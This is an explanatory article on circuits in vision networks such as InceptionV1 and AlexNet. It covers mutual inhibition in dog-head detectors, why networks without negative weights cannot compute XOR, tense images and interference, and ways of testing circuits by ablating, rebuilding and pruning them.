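| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exactly XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when one of two conditions holds but not both. The middle setting behaves like an ordinary OR. Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some "XOR like properties", which fits a strength between those two.

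Repeating the inhibition makes the circuit more like XOR. With k = 0.5 and both inputs at 1, each pathway falls to 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three, so the sum is 0.25. A head that clearly faces one way still produces 1. Unequal inputs separate quickly, with 1 and 0.6 becoming 0.7 and 0.1 after one step, and the weaker pathway falls to 0 after the second. The real layers also have biases and receive new evidence at each step, so these numbers show only what the inhibition tends to do on its own.

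"Both" here means both at about the same position. Two dogs facing each other in a photograph activate the two pathways at different positions, so the pathways needn't suppress each other. A dog looking straight at the camera is a harder case, because its face might weakly activate both pathways. The circuit as described doesn't determine what happens then, but some parts of the head also influence the later detectors without going through either pathway.

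### Why a jumble of parts isn't enough

The network could simply have added up evidence for eyes, snouts and fur wherever they appeared. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training instead produced a circuit in which the positions of these features matter.

An invented example with only two parts shows the difference. A left-facing head has its snout on the left and its neck on the right, and a right-facing head has the reverse. Each part is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't:

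left head = ReLU(snout left + neck right − snout right − neck left − 1)

right head = ReLU(snout right + neck left − snout left − neck right − 1)

The union detector adds these two outputs. The jumble detector adds all four parts, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

| Image | Union detector | Jumble detector |
|---|---|---|
| Snout left, neck right (facing left) | 1 | 1 |
| Snout right, neck left (facing right) | 1 | 1 |
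| Snout and neck both on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Snouts on both sides, no neck | 0 | 1 |
| Snouts and necks on both sides | 0 | 3 |

The jumble detector accepts both real heads, but it responds most strongly to the most impossible image. Changing the weights can't fix this while the detector is a single step. The two real heads together contain one snout and one neck on each side, and so do two scrambled images, one with both parts on the left and the other with both on the right. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same combined total, so no threshold can accept both real heads and reject both scrambled images. The network needs an intermediate layer that treats the two directions as separate cases.

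The real weights depend on position in this way. In the neurons that detect a head with a neck, the head excites the neuron only when it is on the correct side. The final detector's grids also differ between the two pathways, with excitatory regions that extend from the centre in different directions. Olah and colleagues explain that this lets the snouts meet at the same point. The directions are opposite because a left-facing head lies to the right of its snout and a right-facing head lies to the left.

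The two grids are roughly mirror images, much as the curve detectors are rotated versions of one another. Olah and colleagues report that rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers and horizontally flipped pairs become more common. An obvious reason is that dogs in photographs face both ways but are rarely upside down.

Another flipped pair of neurons responds to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each neuron from one side and inhibit it from the other, while other neurons, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. High-low frequency detectors have the same layout, with fine and coarse texture in place of people and dogs.

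The evidence for the dog-head circuit is weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors. It consists mainly of the weights between neurons that Olah and colleagues named by looking at feature visualisations and photographs. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, which would show whether the mutual inhibition matters as much as the diagrams suggest.

### The black-and-white detector and its neighbours

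If we shuffled the weights among the 25 positions in each of a neuron's grids, without changing their values or the neuron's inputs, the invented arch detector would stop detecting arches, and a high-low frequency detector would no longer compare one side with the other. Shuffling would change little in the black-and-white detector if its negative weights are spread fairly evenly over the grid, because colour would still inhibit the neuron from almost anywhere. To understand that neuron, we mostly need to know which neurons it receives input from and the signs of their weights.

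Some closely related neurons do depend on position. Olah and colleagues show mixed3a neurons that compare black and white on one side of a boundary with colour on the other. These neurons come in several orientations. The network builds them from a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor, much as it builds high-low frequency detectors from fine and coarse texture.

Later neurons combine these comparisons into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. Neuron 208 in mixed3b may be one of these detectors. If so, colour around its centre excites it rather than having little effect.

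## What inhibitory weights do

Every circuit described so far depends on negative weights. The black-and-white detector's large weights are mostly negative, and in the dog-head circuit, negative weights let each pathway suppress the other. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports that about half of the weights in a typical deep network are negative. This is probably partly because training usually starts from random weights that are negative as often as positive. But without negative weights, a network could not compute some very simple functions.

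### What excitation alone can't compute

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, studied networks whose weights are all zero or positive and whose biases can take any value. Their only other assumption is that a neuron's output never falls when its weighted sum rises, which is true of ReLU and most other common activation functions.

Such a network preserves order. Take two inputs, x and y, where every number in y is at least as large as the matching number in x. Between x and y, a neuron's weighted sum changes by

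w₁(y₁ − x₁) + w₂(y₂ − x₂) + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ)

None of the weights is negative, and no input value is smaller in y than in x, so the weighted sum can't be smaller for y either. The bias is the same for both inputs, so it doesn't affect the comparison. ReLU can't reverse the order of two sums, so the next layer also receives numbers that are all at least as large for y as for x. The same argument applies to every later layer, so adding layers doesn't let the network respond less to y than to x.

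XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so its output must fall from 1 to 0 when the inputs change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A network without negative weights can't lower its output when an input rises, so it can't compute XOR or even approximate it well. If its output at (1, 0) is within 0.5 of the correct answer, it is above 0.5 there, and so it is also above 0.5 at (1, 1), where the correct answer is 0. Its worst-case error is therefore no smaller than that of a network that always outputs 0.5.

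A single negative weight solves the problem:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron counts the active inputs, and the second fires only if both are active. With a weight of +2 instead of −2, the output for two active inputs would be 4. Wang and colleagues make the same repair in a network with three hidden neurons by flipping the sign of one outgoing weight.

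They also prove three more general limits, which are easiest to see with two inputs. Without negative weights, a neuron can't detect that one input is larger than the other, because raising the smaller input would have to switch the neuron off. It can't respond only when both inputs are in some middle range. And it can't separate two classes if one occupies two disconnected regions, as in XOR. The first limit matters most in early vision, where colour-contrast detectors and high-low frequency detectors compare one side of a patch with the other.

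The proof covers convolutional networks, since a convolution is a weighted sum repeated at many positions. It also covers max-pooling, because the largest of several numbers can't fall unless at least one of them falls. But it does not cover the normalisation step in the Caffe version of InceptionV1, where a rise in one channel can lower another without any negative weight.

The proof also treats each output separately, whereas a classifier chooses the label with the highest output. This comparison can solve XOR because it replaces the subtraction that negative weights would provide. For example, using only positive weights, the output for "exactly one" can be ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the output for "none or both" can be 0.5 + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With no active inputs the two outputs are 0 and 0.5, with one they are 1 and 0.5, and with two they are 2 and 2.5, so the correct label always has the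 higher output. A network could therefore choose the right label without negative weights, but no single neuron inside it could compute XOR.

Wang and colleagues offer their result as a reason why brains have inhibitory connections too. They mention as an exception a jellyfish whose nerve cells only excite one another. It swims slowly while feeding and escapes with fast, strong contractions, switching between the two by changing the electrical properties of its cells. Like the normalisation step, this produces some of the effects of inhibition by other means.

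### Making a detector more specific

XOR needs one negative weight, but InceptionV1 has millions, so the proof doesn't show what most of them are for. Olah and colleagues credit their co-author Gabriel Goh with finding the first circuit motif, their term for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. They describe his motif as "using negative weights for specialization", meaning that negative weights narrow what a detector responds to.

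An invented lemon detector shows how this works. It receives input from three earlier neurons, for yellow, round and fuzzy things:

general detector = ReLU(yellow + round − 1)

specific detector = ReLU(yellow + round − fuzzy − 1)

| Object | Yellow | Round | Fuzzy | General detector | Specific detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

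The general detector can reject the banana, which lacks something the lemon has, but not the tennis ball, which has everything the lemon has plus fuzz. By the order argument, no detector with only positive weights from these three neurons can fire for the lemon and stay silent for the ball. A threshold high enough to silence the detector for the ball would also silence it for the lemon.

A positive weight from a neuron that detects smooth things would also work. However, that neuron would have to stop firing when fuzz appears, so the network would still need a negative weight one layer earlier.

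Hamblin and colleagues argue that the usual description of how networks build features is "fundamentally incomplete" because it leaves out what a detector has to reject. In that description, a rabbit detector is built from detectors for legs, ears and eyes, an eye detector is built from curve detectors, and so on down to detectors for short lines. But a rabbit detector also has to reject other animals, many of which have legs, ears and eyes too.

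In their account, inhibition lets a network build many different features that each respond selectively. They call it the "inhibitory feature surround". They tested this account by disabling inhibitory connections, which they call "virtual lesioning". In their conference abstract, they report that the experiments support the account, but they give no numbers.

### Why the most inhibiting images say little

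Researchers learn what excites a neuron by finding the images that activate it most. The equivalent for inhibition is to find the images that push the neuron's input furthest below zero. Researchers use such images to summarise a neuron and to test whether people understand it. In a common test, a feature counts as interpretable if people who have seen its most exciting and most inhibiting images can sort new images into the two groups.

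This seems to work in neuron 379 of mixed3b, one of the ten curve detectors. The *Distill* article *Curve Detectors* sorts randomly sampled photographs by the neuron's value before the ReLU. The photographs with the highest values contain curves that closely match the neuron's feature visualisation, and those with weakly positive values contain imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat. Values near zero mostly come from straight lines or images with no arcs, though some come from curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves even further from that orientation.

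The images that most inhibit the neuron show curves in the wrong orientation. This doesn't imply that the inhibition is there to stop the neuron from firing on those curves, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero.

ReLU turns both −0.1 and −10 into zero, so the next layer receives the same value for either. Once an input is safely negative, pushing it further down doesn't reduce the training loss. But the difference between activations of 1 and 10 is passed on in full.

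To see which images inhibition matters for, let E be the sum of all the excitatory contributions to a neuron on one image, and let I be the size of all the inhibitory ones. Leaving out the bias, the neuron outputs ReLU(E − I). If we remove the inhibition, it outputs E. Here are four invented images:

| Image | E | I | Value before ReLU | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
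| Contains the feature | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most inhibiting | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Excites and inhibits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing the inhibition changes nothing for the most inhibiting image, which would not have activated the neuron anyway. It matters only for the last image. In general, the output rises by

E − ReLU(E − I) = the smaller of E and I

so inhibition affects the output only to the extent that the same image also excites the neuron. A search for the lowest value before the ReLU looks for a large I and a small E, and with a small E the inhibition has almost nothing to suppress.

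The invented arch detector from the section on curves behaves the same way. Its negative weights remove most of a false response to a straight line, but its output for an upside-down arch would be zero even without them. Yet the value before the ReLU is lower for the upside-down arch (−0.6) than for the straight line (0.04).

The contrast is probably less clear for the real neuron 379, since a curve in the wrong orientation may still weakly excite some of its inputs, and the inhibition would then have some excitation to suppress. Some photographs with values near zero may contain nothing that affects the neuron, while others may strongly excite and inhibit it at the same time. Sorting by the value before the ReLU can't separate these two kinds.

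An experiment by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez at Harvard supports the same conclusion. They report that people could predict a feature's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones. That fits neuron 379, where anyone who has seen its preferred curve might guess that the opposite curve inhibits it most. If people can guess the inhibiting images, those images add little to what the exciting ones show. The experiment doesn't show what the inhibition is for, though, since people could succeed just by picking whatever looks least like the exciting images.

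### Objects and backgrounds

If the asymmetry comes from ReLU, it should disappear in networks whose activations can go below zero. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found evidence of this in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*. They removed either the positive or the negative inputs in networks trained on ImageNet and used feature visualisation to see what changed. Removing positive inputs disrupted the object and its coarse structure, while removing negative inputs mainly altered the texture of the background. This division vanished in networks whose activations could go below zero.

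They also looked for channels whose outgoing weights mostly have the same sign, as in Dale's law, the rule that a biological neuron either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to. In the middle layers, the channels with the most consistently positive weights responded to compact, object-like features, while those with the most consistently negative weights responded to features scattered across the background.

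A negative weight from a neuron that detects tennis courts could also make the lemon detector more specific, because a yellow ball on a court differs from a lemon in a fruit bowl in its surroundings as well as its fuzz. The detector would then wrongly reject a lemon lying on a tennis court, and training might never correct this error because such images are rare.

Results from monkeys are consistent with this idea. When Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around a visual cortex neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly. They say this is likely because the cleared image causes less inhibition.

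Feature visualisation maximises a neuron's activation, so its images leave out most of what inhibits the neuron. The method can show how inhibition shapes an ideal image, but not which ordinary photographs would make the neuron fire by mistake without the inhibition.

### Maximally tense images

The Harvard group's method (see the section on reading weights) searches for those photographs. A maximally tense image strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature, as in the last row of the table above. Without the inhibition, the feature would wrongly fire on it.

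To find such images, the group needs E and I for each photograph. It starts from attributions (activation times gradient) to the feature's value before the ReLU. Attributions to the output after the ReLU would all be zero on these images, because a silent neuron's output doesn't respond to small changes in its inputs.

Normally, a researcher might add up all the attributions to see how strongly an image drives the feature. The group instead adds up the positive and negative ones separately. For example, suppose four earlier neurons have activations of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and their gradients are 0.5, 1, −0.6 and −2:

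| Earlier neuron | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Third | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Fourth | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The positive sum is 2.0 and the negative sum is −1.8, so strong influences nearly cancel. From the total of 0.2 alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that almost nothing in the image concerns this feature.

The fourth neuron has the largest negative gradient, but attribution misses it, as it misses every inactive inhibitor. Searching a large set of photographs for a high negative sum partly solves this problem by finding images on which the inhibitors are active.

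The group then generates two pictures from each tense image, one showing what excites the feature and the other what inhibits it. When the lemon detector is given a tennis ball, the first picture should look yellow and round and the second should look fuzzy. The pair is more informative than a picture of fuzz alone because it also shows what the fuzz counteracts. A second visualisation, an "attribution atlas", maps the different ways images excite or inhibit the feature.

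The result depends on which layer the researcher takes the attributions from. Suppose fuzz silences a neuron for "lemon skin" two layers before the lemon detector. The gradient through that silent neuron is zero, so attributions from any earlier layer show neither the excitation nor the inhibition it received. To see them, the researcher has to study the lemon-skin neuron itself. Inhibition that an earlier layer has already resolved therefore does not show up in the later feature's tense images.

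Attributions also leave out the bias. If the black-and-white detector gets its positive input from a bias, a colourful photograph has a positive sum near zero and doesn't count as tense, even though only inhibition keeps the detector silent. Tense images are better suited to features that get their excitation from the image, as most features presumably do.

### When the cancellation means nothing

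The simplest interpretation of a tense image is that it is a near miss, containing both part of what the feature detects and something that counts as evidence against it. But the group found that large positive and negative attributions can also cancel for a reason unrelated to what the feature detects.

They showed this in toy networks with tasks where it is clear which inputs matter. One task is to output the absolute value of each of several numbers. A separate circuit for each number needs two hidden neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, as in the complex Gabor detectors. Another task is XOR, which the circuit at the start of this section computes with two hidden neurons for each pair of inputs.

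When the network has fewer hidden neurons than that, its circuits have to share them. Each output should still depend only on its own input or pair of inputs, but unrelated inputs also received large positive and negative attributions, which cancelled out.

A smaller example, with three features and only two hidden neurons, shows how this comes about. Feature 1 activates neuron A, feature 2 activates neuron B, and feature 3 activates both. The next layer has one output for each feature:

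output 1 = ReLU(A − B)

output 2 = ReLU(B − A)

output 3 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

| Feature present | A | B | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network identifies all three features correctly when only one is present. If features 1 and 2 appear together and A and B are both 1, it misidentifies them as feature 3.

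When feature 3 is present, output 1 receives +1 from neuron A and −1 from neuron B. The input is tense by the definition above, and output 1 would fire wrongly without the negative weight. Much the same happens in the lemon detector when the image shows a tennis ball.

The negative weights are there for different reasons. Fuzz is good evidence that something isn't a lemon, but feature 3 may be unrelated to feature 1. Feature 3 excites output 1 only because both features use neuron A, and the negative weight from B cancels that excitation. If the network had four hidden neurons, feature 3 could have had its own, and output 1 would not have needed this correction.

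Interpreting the weight from B as a rule would therefore be misleading. If feature 1 were lemons and feature 3 were parked cars, the rule would be that cars count against lemons. The weight does have that effect, but it isn't part of how the network recognises a lemon.

These toy networks may exaggerate or understate the problem in real ones. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are rare and occur independently. In photographs, features often appear together, such as wheels and windows, or dogs and fur. If two such features share neurons, a negative weight that cancels one would also damage the other, so training might arrange features across neurons differently.

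### How many features share a tense image

The Harvard group found that many features in the deeper layers of InceptionV1 have the same tense images. This doesn't fit easily with the simplest reading, in which a tense image is a near miss for the feature. A tennis ball is a near miss for a lemon detector, but it's hard to see how a single photograph could be a near miss for dozens of unrelated features.

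Interference explains it more easily. In the three-feature example, feature 3 is tense for outputs 1 and 2 because it shares a neuron with each. A feature spread over many neurons would be tense for many outputs at once.

The group therefore measures how unique a feature's tense images are, that is, how far the tension belongs to that feature and not to others in the layer as well. Here is a simplified version of the idea. Give each feature a tension score on an image, equal to the smaller of its excitatory and inhibitory sums, and subtract the average score of all the features in the layer:

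uniqueness = the feature's tension − the layer's average tension

Suppose a layer has 100 features, and the lemon detector has a tension of 1 on a photograph of a tennis ball. If every other feature has a tension of 0, the average is 0.01 and the lemon detector's uniqueness is 0.99. If 60 features, including the lemon detector, have a tension of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.6 and its uniqueness falls to 0.4, even though its own sums are the same. Ranking images by uniqueness instead of tension therefore moves images on which many features have high tension down the list, and keeps near the top those that are difficult for this feature in particular.

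Inhibitory weights seem to serve at least two purposes in these networks. Some help compute a feature by rejecting things that resemble it. Others only reduce interference from features that happen to share the same neurons. Both kinds prevent false responses, but only the first belongs in an explanation of what the neuron detects.

Uniqueness is a sensible way to separate the two, but it can go wrong in both directions. A photograph of a wolf could be a real near miss for many of InceptionV1's dog detectors, each of which has to reject it. The wolf would then have low uniqueness even though the inhibition is part of the computation. A very busy photograph could also excite and inhibit nearly everything because it activates so many neurons. Conversely, two unrelated features might share neurons only with each other. Each would then be tense on the other's images and few others, so a repair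 would look like specialisation.

Inhibition that defines a feature should come from related features, while interference should come from a mix of unrelated ones. The black-and-white detector's large negative weights come from colour features, which suggests that they help define it. Some of its smaller negative weights could still be correcting interference, since all its input passes through the 16 shared neurons of the bottleneck.

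## Testing a circuit by editing, rebuilding and pruning it

A diagram of weights can't show whether an inhibitory weight helps define a feature or only corrects interference from a shared neuron. To find out, researchers have to change the network and observe the effect. Olah and colleagues say circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They most thoroughly tested the circuit behind the curve detectors in mixed3b.

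### Seven arguments about curve detectors

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

| Argument | What the researchers do | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimise an image to make the neuron fire, which produces curves | Causal | Whether weaker firing has other causes |
| Dataset examples | Look at photographs that make the neuron fire | Correlational | Whether the neuron responds to the curve or to something that comes with it |
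| Synthetic examples | Draw curves and vary their angle, curvature and background | Causal | Shapes that nobody drew |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs until one detector stops firing and the next one starts | Causal | Which part of the photograph matters |
| Implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | Inspection of the mechanism | What the many small weights do |
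| Use | Check that later neurons use the detectors for circles, spirals and other curved things | Inspection of the mechanism | Whether the later neurons have the right names |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to rebuild the detectors | Reconstruction | Whether the real network works the same way |

Dataset examples are the weakest of these on their own. Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 show clocks, so a researcher can't tell from photographs alone whether it detects curves or clocks. The researcher can find out by testing the neuron on drawings of bare curves. The best drawings raised the neuron's value as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

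Rotating a photograph is also a causal test, but it turns everything in the picture at once. It can therefore show that the ten neurons respond to rotated versions of the same feature, but not what that feature is.

In a blind check, Nick Cammarata of the *Distill* group also sorted more than 800 of the photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded. The photographs that strongly excited the neuron were mostly curves. But the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the group weighted each case by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

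The group attributes the remainder to labelling errors and misfires. Pictures of what had excited the neuron give this some support, because they showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. However, this uses the group's own visualisations to overrule the blind labels, which were supposed to be an independent check.

Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire and that each neuron prefers a different orientation. They don't rule out other causes, but conclude that any must be rare or weak. They say the same seven arguments would work for other features, although some take much more effort for complex ones. For example, making synthetic dog heads requires a 3D model.

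### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The handwritten circuit is the most demanding of the seven arguments, because producing a working detector by hand requires a precise understanding. In his 2020 talk, Olah calls it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for writing a program from a description of what another program does, without copying its code. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

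Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the work as three steps familiar from biology and neuroscience. In the first, decomposition, the researchers sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. In the second, localisation, they traced which families feed which. This gave them a simple plan in which Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, these combine into proper line and early curve detectors, and those combine into full curve detectors. In the third, recomposition, they set the weights of a blank network to follow the plan.

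The finished copy has roughly 50,000 parameters. A short program can produce so many because the weights within a family are rotated versions of one another. For example, suppose an early curve detector has orientation α and a full one has orientation β. An invented rule could set the weight at each position along the full detector's curve to

weight = 0.2 · cos(α − β)

and to zero everywhere else. The weight is then +0.2 for matching orientations and −0.2 for opposite ones. With ten early detectors, ten full detectors and a 5-by-5 grid between each pair, this one line fills in 2,500 weights.

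The researchers then showed both networks the same synthetic curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. However, the natural neurons respond to curves largely regardless of colour and texture, while the artificial ones are much less robust to such changes. Some of the small weights left out of the artificial neurons may provide that robustness.

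Rabiza takes the close resemblance as a sign that the decomposition accurately reflects how the real circuit is organised. Resemblance alone doesn't establish this, because different circuits can produce the same outputs, as the two possible wirings of the black-and-white detector did. The argument is stronger here because the researchers took their plan from InceptionV1's own weights. If they had seriously misread those weights, the plan probably would not have produced a working curve detector.

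A stricter test would be to replace the ten real neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and measure how many more photographs the network misclassifies. The handmade neurons would probably do worse on photographs than on clean drawings, since photographs are full of colour and texture.

### Deleting a dog-head neuron

Olah's talk also describes an edit to the trained network. The group removed the neuron that detects a head with a neck facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. We would expect this error if the account of the dog-head circuit is right, but it is hard to explain if the neuron only responds to a jumble of dog parts.

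The slides give no numbers for the result, so we can't tell how large or how specific the effect was. These invented accuracies show what to look for:

| | Animals facing left | Animals facing right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 80% | 80% |
| After it, if the neuron handles right-facing heads | 79% | 50% |
| After it, if the neuron handles heads in general | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy on right-facing animals falls in both of the last two rows, so the left-facing animals serve as the control that distinguishes the two explanations. Deleting a different neuron from the same layer would be a second control.

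Deleting the neuron tests what it contributes, but not whether the left and right pathways need to inhibit each other. To test that, a researcher would set only the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero. In the simplified circuit from the section on position, this inhibition matters only when an image contains evidence for both directions. The network's overall accuracy might therefore barely change even if the account is correct, so the test would need images chosen to contain both.

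A researcher also has to decide what to put in place of a deleted neuron's output. Zero is a natural choice for a dog-head detector, which is inactive on most images, but a poor one for a neuron that is active by default. If the black-and-white detector's output is always zero, later layers receive the signal that normally indicates colour, even when the image is grey. One alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many images.

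*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to check circuits in language models trained to have few non-zero weights. The researchers also remove the parts they consider important, to confirm that this destroys performance. They acknowledge that their circuits still fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

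Causal scrubbing would work well for the curve detectors. A researcher could replace an early detector's activations on a photograph of a plate with its activations on a photograph of a wheel that has the same curve in the same place. If only the curve matters, the full detector's response should stay the same.

### Pruning what a neuron doesn't need

The *Distill* group chose by hand which connections to include in its diagrams. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies such a choice and how much of a neuron's behaviour survives without the rest of the network. Their method removes connections automatically and measures the effect on the neuron.

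They prune whole kernels by setting all their weights to zero. A kernel is the grid of weights between one earlier neuron and one later one. They don't retrain the network afterwards, because they want to find a circuit that already exists in it.

Testing every combination of kernels isn't feasible. One of the neurons they studied has 12,864 kernels leading to it, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them. They therefore score each kernel and keep the highest-scoring ones.

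The score that worked best overall, ActGrad, starts from the kernel's own contribution at each position of the image. It multiplies that contribution by the rate at which the target neuron's activation changes with it, drops the sign, and averages over all positions. Suppose a kernel contributes 2, −1 and 0 at three positions, and the rate is 0.5 at each. Its score is

(|2 × 0.5| + |−1 × 0.5| + |0 × 0.5|) / 3 = 0.5

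If we kept the signs, the excitatory and inhibitory contributions would partly cancel and the score would be only about 0.17.

The method adds up these scores over many images, so an inhibitory kernel whose input is inactive on one image can still get a nonzero score from others.

Hamblin and colleagues tested two other scores of this kind. SNIP uses the weights themselves instead of the contributions they produce. FORCE recalculates the SNIP score as it prunes in ten rounds, since a kernel's importance can change once others are gone. As a baseline, they kept the kernels with the largest weights.

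The baseline did worse than all three, and an invented example shows why. One route to the target has a weight of 2 followed by a weight of 0.01, and another has 0.5 followed by 0.6. Ranked by size, the first route's early weight looks four times as important as the second's, but its effect on the target is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The gradient includes the later weight, so it ranks the two correctly.

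### How much survives the pruning

Hamblin and colleagues ran the comparison on AlexNet, VGG11, an Inception network and ResNet18, using 60 randomly chosen neurons from each. They also used a version of AlexNet they had trained further to push many kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.55% to 53.03%. They measured how well a pruned circuit preserved a neuron's responses by running the same 2,000 photographs through the full network and the circuit, then correlating the neuron's activations in the two. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall together exactly.

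They then pruned circuits for all 896 neurons in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the sparser version of the network, every neuron kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. The neurons differed widely when more were removed. A few still worked with only 0.1% of their kernels, but at that size about 81% of the circuits had no connected path from the image to the neuron, compared with about 6% when 1% of the kernels were left.

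The most striking example is neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Pruning cut its circuit from 12,864 kernels to 13, while the neuron's activations stayed highly correlated with the originals. The pruned circuit is small enough to draw in full, back to the pixels. Its strongest connections detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre, which is much simpler than the neuron's feature visualisation suggests.

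But correlation is a lenient measure. If a neuron outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs and its pruned circuit outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is still 1. Hamblin and colleagues also ignore the sign of the correlation, so outputs of −1, −2 and −3 would score 1 as well. They reason that the original values are easy to recover from the pruned ones. But the next layer was trained on the original values, so a circuit with a perfect score might not work if put back in the network.

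Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation either. For the black-and-white detector, this measure could therefore miss the loss of a constant positive input, which may be what makes the neuron fire.

### Splitting a neuron into subcircuits

The same scores can show whether a neuron uses different connections for different images. Neuron 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the sparser AlexNet responds both to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two share a hidden feature, a circuit pruned to keep the response to terriers should also keep the response to the cylinders.

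Hamblin and colleagues pruned a separate circuit for each of two image categories. As they removed more kernels, each circuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers randomly split the combined images into two halves and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits behaved alike and overlapped heavily, so the differences between the first two came from the categories and not from the pruning.

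One neuron in AlexNet's fourth layer seems to detect concentric circles. To test how it works, researchers drew quarter-circle arcs at different angles and sizes, then pruned the network to a circuit that preserved the neuron's response to one of them. The pruned circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit for a different angle shared less than 10% of its kernels with the first. The neuron therefore seems to rely on mostly separate kernels for arcs at different angles, which supports the idea that networks assemble shapes from simpler curves.

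The neuron's values were negative for right-angled corners of every orientation and size, and this inhibition had its own circuits. Hamblin and colleagues had predicted the inhibition because without it the neuron might respond to squares as well as circles. A corner's ends line up with those of an arc, so a corner should partly excite the arc detectors. The negative response to corners is therefore better evidence of specialisation than a negative response to an image that looks nothing like a circle would be.

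### Circuits for whole categories

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extended the method from single neurons to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. It introduced circuit substitution accuracy, a measure of how well a pruned circuit can replace the original output. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

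Pruning often improved the score. At its peak, the median circuit reached 188% of the full network's score with 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that inhibition in the full network settles conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition.

That is plausible, but a circuit that outperforms the original isn't a faithful copy of it. An explanation of how AlexNet recognises a category should also account for the photographs AlexNet misclassifies. Removing inhibition could also make an output fire more readily on every photograph. The output would then correctly identify more photographs of its own category but also produce more false alarms, which matter as much as the successes.

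The circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections, so some categories depend on almost entirely different connections and others on nearly the same ones.

### Finding circuits automatically

Recent methods search for circuits automatically, and researchers usually judge the results by two standards. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task on its own, and complete if the network can't do the task without it.

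A circuit can be faithful even if the detector works just as well without it. Suppose a bus detector fires if either of two separate routes is active, and both are active on every photograph of a bus. Either route alone is enough to recognise buses, so each is faithful, but removing one makes no difference because the other remains. Someone who found one route and tested only its faithfulness would miss the other.

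Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single image and the neurons that respond unusually strongly to it. They silence one of these neurons and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. If a later neuron's activation falls a lot, and many of the same photographs strongly activate both neurons, they connect the two and repeat the process from the later neuron. For a photograph of a scoreboard, this method found 17 circuits in the network ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

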